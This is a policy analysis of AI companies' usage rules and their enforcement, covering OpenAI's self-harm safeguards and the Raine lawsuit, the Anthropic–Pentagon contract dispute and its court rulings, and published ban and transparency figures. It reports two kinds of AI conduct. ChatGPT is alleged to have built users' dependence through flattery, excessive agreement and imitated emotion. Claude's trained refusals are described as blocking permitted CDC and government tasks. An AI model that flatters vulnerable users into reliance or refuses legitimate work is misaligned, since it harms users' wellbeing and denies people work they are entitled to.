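OpenAI had rules for the product as well, in its Model Spec and its training. According to Gizmodo, the company trained ChatGPT to respond to people who wanted to hurt themselves by acknowledging their feelings, suggesting real-world help and refusing to comply. These rules mostly cover how to answer a message. They give much less guidance on what role a chatbot should avoid taking on over several months, such as being the only one a lonely person talks to. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could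 get worse in long conversations, where dependence is most likely to develop.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm content and that no one intervened. It also alleges that OpenAI could automatically block conversations and did so for requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to for self-harm.

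If these allegations are accurate, OpenAI's software had applied a definition of self-harm hundreds of times, but the company had no rule about what it owed someone whose messages kept matching that definition.

OpenAI's reply shows why it matters whom a rule is addressed to. In November 2025 the company argued in court that the death resulted at least partly from misuse of ChatGPT. It noted that its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for suicide or self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The last point is a real defense, because it concerns what the product did. The misuse argument is much less attractive, because OpenAI is treating a suicidal teenager as a customer in breach of contract, when the rule was presumably meant to protect him.

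OpenAI's safety framework covered catastrophes, so it would not have filled the gap left by the usage policy, which covered users' conduct. Harm that builds up slowly, one person at a time, fits the framework's criteria poorly, and the framework had no threshold for emotional dependence that could have delayed a model's release. The harm the Raines alleged came from a product working roughly as designed for a person who was not trying to misuse it.

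In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the lawyers in seven similar lawsuits allege that ChatGPT's design fostered dependency through a memory full of intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, excessive agreement with the user, pressure to keep talking, and constant availability. Many people like several of these features, and none of them is a use that a usage policy could prohibit.

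In that February 3, 2026 order, the court joined the Raine case with eleven others and paused them all until a new judge took over. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, had opposed this, while OpenAI had supported it. The proceeding was still at an early stage on August 4, when MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the lawyers who will lead it for the plaintiffs. It has kept growing since, and in October an advocacy group filed four more suits that it expects to join the proceeding. Eight state attorneys general separately sued OpenAI that month. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to build dependency.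 Suing over misleading promises helps the states because they do not need to find a policy that OpenAI broke.

OpenAI's fixes since then have mostly been to the product. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. That fall it also introduced parental controls, and by April 2026 it had worked on recognizing warning signs across long conversations. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published in August 2026, announced that users who give an age of 13 to 17, or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18, would automatically get a version with stronger protections.

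OpenAI describes its parental alerts rather narrowly. In April it wrote that parents "may be notified" in rare cases where its software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but received no alerts. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk, though it found that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

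These silent alerts do not necessarily break OpenAI's promise, since "may" does not commit the company to anything and a reviewer could decide that a tester's messages did not show acute distress. But parents will reasonably expect more from a feature described as notifying them about dangerous chats. A shortage of reviewers could also explain the silence. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing conversations it has to read, and an alert that needs human confirmation cannot go out until someone has reviewed it.

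### Would broader rules have prevented the harm?

A broader definition of harm would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others.

| Case | What was wrong with the rule | Effect of a broader rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | The referral threshold required imminent danger | Would have produced a referral; might have prevented the attack | Police attention for people who were never dangerous |
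| Grok | "Pornographic" left out degrading images | Little by itself, since a general ban on harm already existed | Refusal of ordinary photo editing |
| Meta | A detailed permission overrode a general ban | Little, unless Meta also deleted the permission | Very small |
| Raine | The rule addressed the user, not the product | None, or worse than none | Distressed people lose access to help |

OpenAI says that its looser test would have led to a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case. The number of mistaken referrals depends on how far the test is loosened. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year. If one in ten is mistaken, police would question, or perhaps detain, 80 people a year over something they typed to a chatbot. Many would accept this if the other referrals stopped even a few murders. Reporting every account banned for violence would be harder to justify, because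 when a harm is rare, even an accurate rule flags mostly innocent people. OpenAI has not published how many such accounts there are, but many presumably belong to people who were drunk, joking or writing horror stories.

Needless referrals also do harm that a count of them would not show. A police force that receives hundreds of weak reports may give less attention to a strong one. In some countries a visit from the police is itself dangerous. People who are frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to ChatGPT, which then cannot steer them toward help.

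OpenAI's test for referring a user to the police is stricter than its test for adding safeguards to a model. It adds safeguards when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, but in June 2025 it required credible planning before it would make a referral. Some difference is justified, because an unnecessary referral can put someone in jail, which is worse than inconveniencing a biologist with an unnecessary filter. But a company has options between banning a user and calling the police. It could stop requiring that a threat be imminent, still require that it be credible, and pass the less urgent cases to threat assessment specialists in countries that have them. It could also review closed accounts after a few months and check for signs that the person has returned. I think this would have been a better rule for Tumbler Ridge, where the reviewers seem to have been worried about the person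 but unsure when they might act.

A much broader rule for Grok might forbid editing any photograph of a real person without that person's consent. xAI cannot check consent, so the rule would either depend on the user's word or block harmless edits such as brightening a holiday picture. A ban on "degrading" edits would cover the bruises and the swastika, but reviewers would disagree about whether it covered political cartoons. A narrow rule about the edit itself could have stopped the undressing by forbidding Grok to remove or reduce the clothing of a person in an uploaded photograph. Software can compare the original and edited pictures, and nobody has to decide whether the result is pornographic. This rule would inconvenience swimwear shops and costume designers, but they have other tools. Humiliating edits that leave the person clothed would still need a separate, vaguer rule.

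Meta already had a broad rule, and the problem came from the more detailed text Meta wrote under it. The remedy was to delete a few lines of that text. A prohibition on romantic conversation with minors needs some care in drafting, since a teenager may want to discuss a first breakup or rehearse a scene from *Romeo and Juliet*, and neither requires the chatbot to play the teenager's partner. This difficulty is minor compared with the drawbacks in the other cases.

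A broader ban on users discussing self-harm would have been harmful. It would have put more people like Adam Raine in breach of the rules, strengthened OpenAI's argument about misuse, and given the company grounds to close the accounts of people who had told nobody else. A requirement on how the product responds might have helped. For example, after repeated flags, ChatGPT could stop all discussion of methods, shorten its sessions, keep raising the subject of outside help, and bring in a human reviewer. It is uncertain whether even this would help, because ending a conversation abruptly could make a desperate person feel rejected. Clinicians would have to test which response works best.

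OpenAI also could not treat self-harm the way it treats threats to others. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported the company's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning. That is roughly 6,000 times as many people in a week as OpenAI referred to the police over violence in a quarter. No emergency service could visit them all, and most would probably be better served by a good reply, a helpline that answers, or a friend they had named in advance. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adults choose such a contact.

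## Military contracts: named prohibitions or any lawful use

A government can negotiate its own terms with an AI company, while consumers have to accept the usage policy as written. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on two prohibitions, and the government responded by declaring the company a national security risk.

### From general bans to negotiated terms

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses. OpenAI then deleted the phrase but kept its rule against developing weapons or harming people. It said the old wording left it unclear whether the company could help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools for securing open-source software. The complaint was fair, because the ban depended on who the customer was, and a literal reading covered even staff scheduling at an army hospital.

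The same explanation does not work for Google. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violates international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity. The pledges therefore never prevented harmless military work, and dropping them in February 2025 removed limits on dangerous uses. Google replaced the pledges with general commitments to human oversight, international law and human rights.

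Anthropic's public policy prohibits many military activities, including work on fire-control software and "battlefield management", but Anthropic can adapt these restrictions by contract to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the policy bans weapons work, yet US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That use did not necessarily break Anthropic's rules, because the Pentagon had its own version of the policy.

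The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that version. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While both prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts of the same size.

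### How the dispute developed

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, so Google, OpenAI and xAI faced the same demand.

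Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, for three months. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

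Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying the Pentagon's latest draft "made virtually no progress" on the two uses.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

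The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted the letter as covering the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon, but not contractors' other business. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "we are very close here".

### Two courts and two rulings

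The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. The law at issue in the case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. Anthropic had also presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She concluded that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

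The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, ruling 2–1 under a 2018 supply chain law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested.

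The two judges in the majority had shown their concerns in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". This is true of every large AI model. In the California case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals, so the only difference left was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

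On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. In November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing, with no settlement.

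Neither ruling depended on what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. The rulings matter to a company drafting a military contract mainly because they affect how much money it could lose by insisting on a prohibition. Anthropic told the California court that reinstating all the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If the appeals court's decision stands, a vendor that insists on a named prohibition could lose its business with defense contractors as well as the sale.

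### What "mass" and "domestic" cover

Anthropic named its two prohibitions but did not define them very precisely in public. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports the company's lawsuit but points out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. Aircraft that film traffic and cameras outside the Pentagon that match every visitor's face against pictures of known terrorists are both literally mass surveillance, and both are legal.

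The word "mass" in "mass surveillance" might refer to the number of people whose records the model reads or the number it singles out. A search through the phone records of five million people for 20 suspects is mass surveillance by the first measure but not the second. If only the second counts, an agency could search everyone's records as long as each search returned a short list.

It is also unclear whether surveillance means collecting data or analyzing it. Wittes recommends limiting the term to covert collection, so that Claude could still study disease records or work out where Americans live in an area the military might bomb. This would make the rule much clearer, but it would no longer cover the harm that worried Amodei most. He gave the example of the government buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which it can already do without a warrant, and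 using AI to assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. In that example, the data is collected before the model is used. A better definition might cover analysis that produces profiles of named or identifiable people, while still allowing disease statistics and population maps.

"Domestic" could refer to a place or to a nationality. A foreign student in Chicago is in the country but is not a "U.S. person", which in surveillance law mostly means a citizen or permanent resident. An American on holiday in Paris is a U.S. person outside the country. Amodei's phrase "mass domestic surveillance" seems to include surveillance of the student, while "mass surveillance of Americans", which the company also used, includes surveillance of the tourist.

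### What "fully autonomous" covers

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the selection and the engagement of targets. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 distinguishes three kinds of weapon system. In a semiautonomous system, a person selects the targets. In a supervised system, the weapon selects them, but an operator can watch and stop it. An unsupervised weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

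The word "entirely" makes Amodei's definition narrow. It probably leaves out supervised weapons, since an operator who can stop the attack is still involved. It also leaves out weapons whose operators approve every target without thinking. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) cites Israel's Lavender system, whose users spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target and compared themselves to a stamp of approval. A rule that required a minimum review time, or a record of how often reviewers rejected a target, would be harder to satisfy with a token reviewer.

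Wittes asks whether Anthropic would really object to Claude helping defensive systems shoot down drones and missiles. Such a system selects and engages targets, so it meets Amodei's definition. It may not count as "lethal autonomous warfare", the phrase in Anthropic's lawsuit, because its targets are machines, although falling debris regularly kills people. The military has a strong reason to automate this work because an incoming missile may leave no time to get a person's approval. An exception for weapons that attack only uncrewed objects would permit most missile defense, but also an autonomous strike on an empty power station.

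The dispute over autonomous weapons may have been hypothetical, since the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any leading AI model inside one. Amodei objected to the weapons' current reliability rather than to the weapons in principle, and he offered to help with research on making them reliable. So the contract could have named a test that a model must pass before the ban lapses, though both sides would have had to agree on how many mistakes are acceptable.

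### OpenAI's agreement of February 28

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's. The contract language OpenAI published is looser than the red lines, because it starts by allowing "all lawful purposes" and ties most of its limits to existing law.

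The clause on weapons bans using AI to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". The Congressional Research Service explains that the Department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not mean manual control. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. Unless some other rule requires human control, the clause may prohibit almost nothing.

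OpenAI relies more on providing the model only through the cloud, and says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. Cloud-only access is a useful obstacle for a drone that has to work without a connection, but a less convincing one for a weapon with a reliable link, since a model in a data center could choose the targets and send them to the weapon.

On surveillance, the first text barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". That ban might not have applied to monitoring under any constraint at all. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* explains that the words "private information" also would not have covered location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Amodei had complained about much the same purchases.

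After a public backlash, OpenAI announced additional language on March 2 that bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. A second sentence, added "for the avoidance of doubt", prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including through commercially acquired data. This sentence may be the only one that covers the tourist in Paris, since it omits the word "domestic". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction but asks whether those agencies could have another part of the Pentagon run searches for them.

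OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published language only partly supports this, because it gives a date for Directive 3000.09 but not for the surveillance laws or the "Department policy" that may require human control.

### One location dataset under both texts

Suppose the Pentagon buys a broker's dataset with the locations of 10 million phones, nearly all abroad. About 100,000 of the phones belong to Americans. An analyst asks the model which phones have visited a foreign militia's training camp. It finds 400, and 12 of them apparently belong to Americans, because they are usually at addresses in Ohio overnight.

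| Step | Text of February 28 | Text of March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon buys the data to find foreigners | Permits it | Permits it |
| The model searches all 10 million phones for visits to the camp | Permits it | Probably permits it, since nobody set out to monitor Americans |
| The analyst asks where the 12 Americans went next | Probably permits it | Probably forbids it |
| The analyst has the model profile all 100,000 Americans | Unclear | Forbids it on an ordinary reading |

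The amendment makes no difference until the analyst takes an interest in particular Americans. Until then, the government can say that it found them by accident, even though anyone who buys 10 million locations knows that some will belong to Americans. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, it acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans without "deliberately" tracking any of them.

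Even the last two rows are less certain than they look. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. OpenAI's text counts against that reading because it mentions the "use" of purchased data, but the published language does not define "tracking" or "monitoring".

Anthropic's prohibition might have protected the 12 Americans less well than OpenAI's amendment, because tracking 12 people is hardly "mass" surveillance. But Anthropic's prohibition would have covered the 100,000 profiles more clearly, because it did not depend on whether the surveillance was deliberate or lawful. A contract could avoid both weaknesses by restricting what the model may show. For example, the model could hide any phone that is usually in the United States overnight unless the analyst enters a court order number. Software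 could apply this rule without assessing anyone's intent, although the rule would protect some foreign visitors and miss Americans who live abroad.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that an elected government, acting within the law, should decide how its armed forces operate. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the dispute was much more about personalities and politics than policy.

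There is also a practical argument, and the vagueness of Anthropic's wording strengthens it. A commander who depends on Claude needs to know in advance what it may do, but Anthropic might change its interpretation of "mass" during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time for exceptions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic then confirmed that it did not object to that use, and the court found no evidence that it had sought any role in operations beyond its usage restrictions. Still, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the decision gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. More precise prohibitions would have reduced the uncertainty, as would a promise not to withdraw the model during an operation.

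Parnell also said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Pentagon has no interest in it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, a clause against it should have restricted the Pentagon little. The Pentagon accepted a surveillance clause from OpenAI within days, so it apparently did not object to a company's contract mentioning the subject. The most likely reason it treated the two companies differently is that OpenAI's clause relied on existing law, which the government's own lawyers interpret, while Anthropic wanted to prohibit some legal uses.

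The companies' case for contractual limits depends on the limit. Anthropic knows how Claude fails, so its refusal to supply the model for autonomous weapons resembles a crane maker's load limit. It has no similar expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Its best argument for limiting surveillance is that the law has fallen behind the technology and a seller may decline to take part in the meantime. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company is a good place to make these rules. Congress could settle the matter, but it has not legislated on the military's use of AI models.

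Critics of "any lawful use" say a ban tied to existing law adds little. Wittes calls a ban on unlawful surveillance redundant because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses. Laperruque says the laws named in OpenAI's contract have rarely prevented large surveillance programs. Under one of those laws, the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade. The government has never published its legal argument for buying location data without a warrant, and no independent court has ruled on the question. In practice, "lawful" therefore means whatever government lawyers have privately concluded it means. OpenAI interprets its own safety framework, but the customer is the first to interpret the limits in this clause.

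An explicit prohibition can be worth having even if the law already forbids the same use. The law professor Michael Dorf, in an article summarized by Verdict, argues that both of Anthropic's disputed uses may already be unlawful but that the company had sound reasons to want them explicitly excluded. One advantage is that a contract may be quicker to enforce than the law. If the government breaks a law in secret, the people affected may never learn enough to sue, whereas OpenAI says it could terminate its contract over a violation. But a company can do this only if it learns of the violation and is willing to disagree with the government about the law.

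### Who could detect a breach on a classified network

Anthropic almost certainly could not have detected a breach of its contractual restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes them as a "purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce. The version of Claude for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts. It would have learned of a violation only if the Pentagon reported itself or someone leaked the information.

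OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect. The company runs its own classifiers, keeps control of its safeguards, and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. It says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The classifiers could probably detect an analyst's request for profiles of thousands of people in Ohio. They would have more trouble with a table of anonymous phone numbers and coordinates, which doesn't show the owners' nationality or why the Pentagon bought it. Whether surveillance was "deliberate" depends on facts that may be in another file or not written down at all.

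The engineers could ask about those facts, but their clearances come from the government, and they could not lawfully publish classified details of what they saw. If OpenAI ended the contract over a violation, it might not be able to say why. Journalists sometimes uncover this kind of information, as they did about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud, but less of it is available to them when the whole system is classified. Inspectors general and congressional committees can see classified material. Congress already receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons and could require a similar one on searches of Americans' data.

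A company can also train a model to refuse forbidden tasks, which works on a classified network even if nobody outside can see the requests. However, the model may also refuse permitted tasks. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The appeals court also cited built-in refusals, among other features, in the Pentagon's favor. Such refusals give the Pentagon a reason to distrust the supplier, whereas it can easily accept a contract limit that only it can enforce. Anthropic could reduce that distrust by listing the trained refusals in the contract and letting the Pentagon test them before it installs the model.

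## What outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot read customers' conversations with ChatGPT or Claude, even on ordinary commercial services. To judge whether a company followed one of its rules, they have to rely on what the company publishes, what users report and what journalists find.

The wording of a rule affects how much outsiders can check. If a company promises to publish a safety report on the day it releases a model, anyone can check the date. An outsider checking a promise to ban everyone who uploads child sexual abuse material needs the company's records, but would mostly agree with the company about which cases to count. An outsider checking a promise to ban people for abusive behavior needs the records and also needs to know what the company means by "abusive".

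### Banned accounts and appeals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
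| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and appeals became about three times as likely to succeed. Misuse may have increased, Anthropic may have caught more of it, or its software may have started banning more innocent people. The figures fit all three explanations because Anthropic does not break them down by reason. The total apparently covers violations of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on which countries can use Claude, so a ban for planning a bombing would count the same as a ban for logging in from an unsupported country.

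Appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans were mistaken. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal. If the banned users who didn't appeal had been as likely to win as those who did, the total number of mistaken bans would be about 1.2 million. That is probably much too high, since people who know they were running a scam have little reason to appeal. The true number could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

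Anthropic also does not say how many accounts it has, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it bans. The closest figure it gives is that its monthly users in the European Union were "well below" 45 million in the six months to October 2025. Nor do the ban totals show how many people were banned, since one spammer can open thousands of accounts.

The next ban total will be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic has been able to act on suspicion since November 12. If bans rise again, part of the increase could come from that lower standard of evidence.

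OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* lists child-safety reports and government requests for user data, but gives no total for banned accounts or appeals.

Both companies publish more detailed figures for some of their services in the EU, where the law requires it. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company sorts its actions by type of violation, method of detection and kind of restriction. The worldwide figures lack this breakdown, but the counting rules make the EU figures hard to use. If OpenAI removes a post and closes the account, it counts two actions. It records warnings as suspensions. It lists a complaint under the category the user chose, even if its reviewers acted because of a different violation, so its figures for harassment complaints may include posts that broke some other rule.

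Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai. According to the report, Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each designed to detect specific kinds of violation. Anthropic must therefore know roughly which harms lead to most of its enforcement, and could probably publish the number of bans by category without much extra work.

### Figures for a single harm

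Child safety has the best figures of any harm category. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organization that passes them to the police. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from software that recognizes new material, and 193 concerned other abuse, such as grooming. These add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the same period.

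The figures are useful because the category is narrow and fairly precise. OpenAI says it reports every instance to NCMEC and immediately bans the account, a fixed response that someone could audit. NCMEC, an outside organization, can also compare the published total with its own records.

Outsiders cannot tell even from these figures which company has the bigger problem or the better detection. OpenAI filed more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic, but ChatGPT has far more users. OpenAI can also file several reports about one user or one image, and it counts follow-up reports. Anthropic's figures are also hard to compare over time. In the first half of 2025, when it described using only hash matching, it reported 613 pieces of content. It has since added the software for new material and started counting reports instead of pieces.

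Anthropic has also given a figure for cyber-related bans, though not as a regular statistic. In a study of attackers' methods, it used 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in six of those months, so either cyber bans are a tiny share of the total or the 832 are only a selection of them.

### What threat reports add

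Both companies also publish accounts of individual operations they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts its cases into seven areas of harm but warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, so the number of cases in an area is weak evidence of how common that kind of misuse is.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has the same limitation. It describes the accounts behind an operation as "a cluster" or "a small set", which could mean five accounts or five hundred. OpenAI had reported disrupting over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but networks have no standard size.

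Outsiders can sometimes confirm part of a case. OpenAI described scammers who posed as law firms and offered to recover money that their victims had already lost to fraud. The FBI had publicly warned about the same scam. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that infected hotel guests' devices through the WiFi, and Microsoft had published its own analysis of the method in July. Outsiders also give developers information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) explains that the company's investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp.

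When outsiders confirm that the misuse was real, it becomes more believable that the company enforced its rule in that case, but this does not show how many similar groups the company missed. Estimates of the damage are weaker still. OpenAI thought a fake dating agency was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, and it said it could not verify their claims.

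### Whether a company applies a rule evenly

A total cannot show whether a company treats similar users alike. Suppose 1,000 operators of fake accounts support a country's government, 1,000 support the opposition, and all of them break the same rule.

| | Government supporters banned | Opposition supporters banned | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even enforcement | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Biased enforcement | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

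A broader category makes the problem worse. If the company reports these bans together with 49,000 spam bans as "deceptive activity", it could stop enforcing the rule against political operators and the total would fall by only 2%, which outsiders could mistake for ordinary variation. Outsiders could see the change if the company published a separate figure for political operations, but they still could not see the bias.

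To find the bias, an outsider would need to know how many people on each side broke the rule, including those the company missed. Independent reviewers could estimate this by judging a random sample of conversations. Anthropic's study of election conversations used a sample of 250,000, so the method is practical, but it works well only if the definition is precise. If the reviewers and the company read "deceptive" differently, they could get different results for the two sides even if the company had no preference between them.

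Researchers could also create matched accounts that make the same forbidden requests for opposing parties and see which accounts the company bans. This would break the rule they were testing, so they would need the company's permission, or at least a promise that it would not ban or sue them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. One is whether a company publishes its policy on suing outside researchers. Five others cover whether it discloses who may use its model, which uses it allows or forbids, how it enforces its usage policy, its enforcement statistics, and how its rules differ between regions.

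The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects a harder test, since 55 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. Companies did comparatively well on indicators about how people use the models, which include the usage policy indicators. They averaged 17.8 points out of 36 on this group, compared with 9.2 out of 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind their models.

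Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI earned except two, one for disclosures about rewards for reporting flaws and one for disclosures about deleting data. Neither point came from the five usage policy indicators, so OpenAI did not outscore Anthropic on any of them. This is consistent with the difference in what the two companies publish about bans.

A company can earn credit on the index for publishing statistics even if they wouldn't reveal uneven enforcement. The 2025 edition also dropped the usage policy indicators on whether a company justifies its enforcement decisions and lets users appeal them. So a company could now earn all five points without telling a banned user which rule they had broken.

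### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 index. That year it also showed how hard it can be for a supplier to check whether its customers follow a rule, even a fairly clear one.

Microsoft's standard terms barred customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. After employees and activists protested its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft reviewed that work and hired an outside firm to help. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

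In August, the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in both the company and the military. Microsoft opened a second review, led by a law firm. On September 25, Microsoft announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defense ministry. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work.

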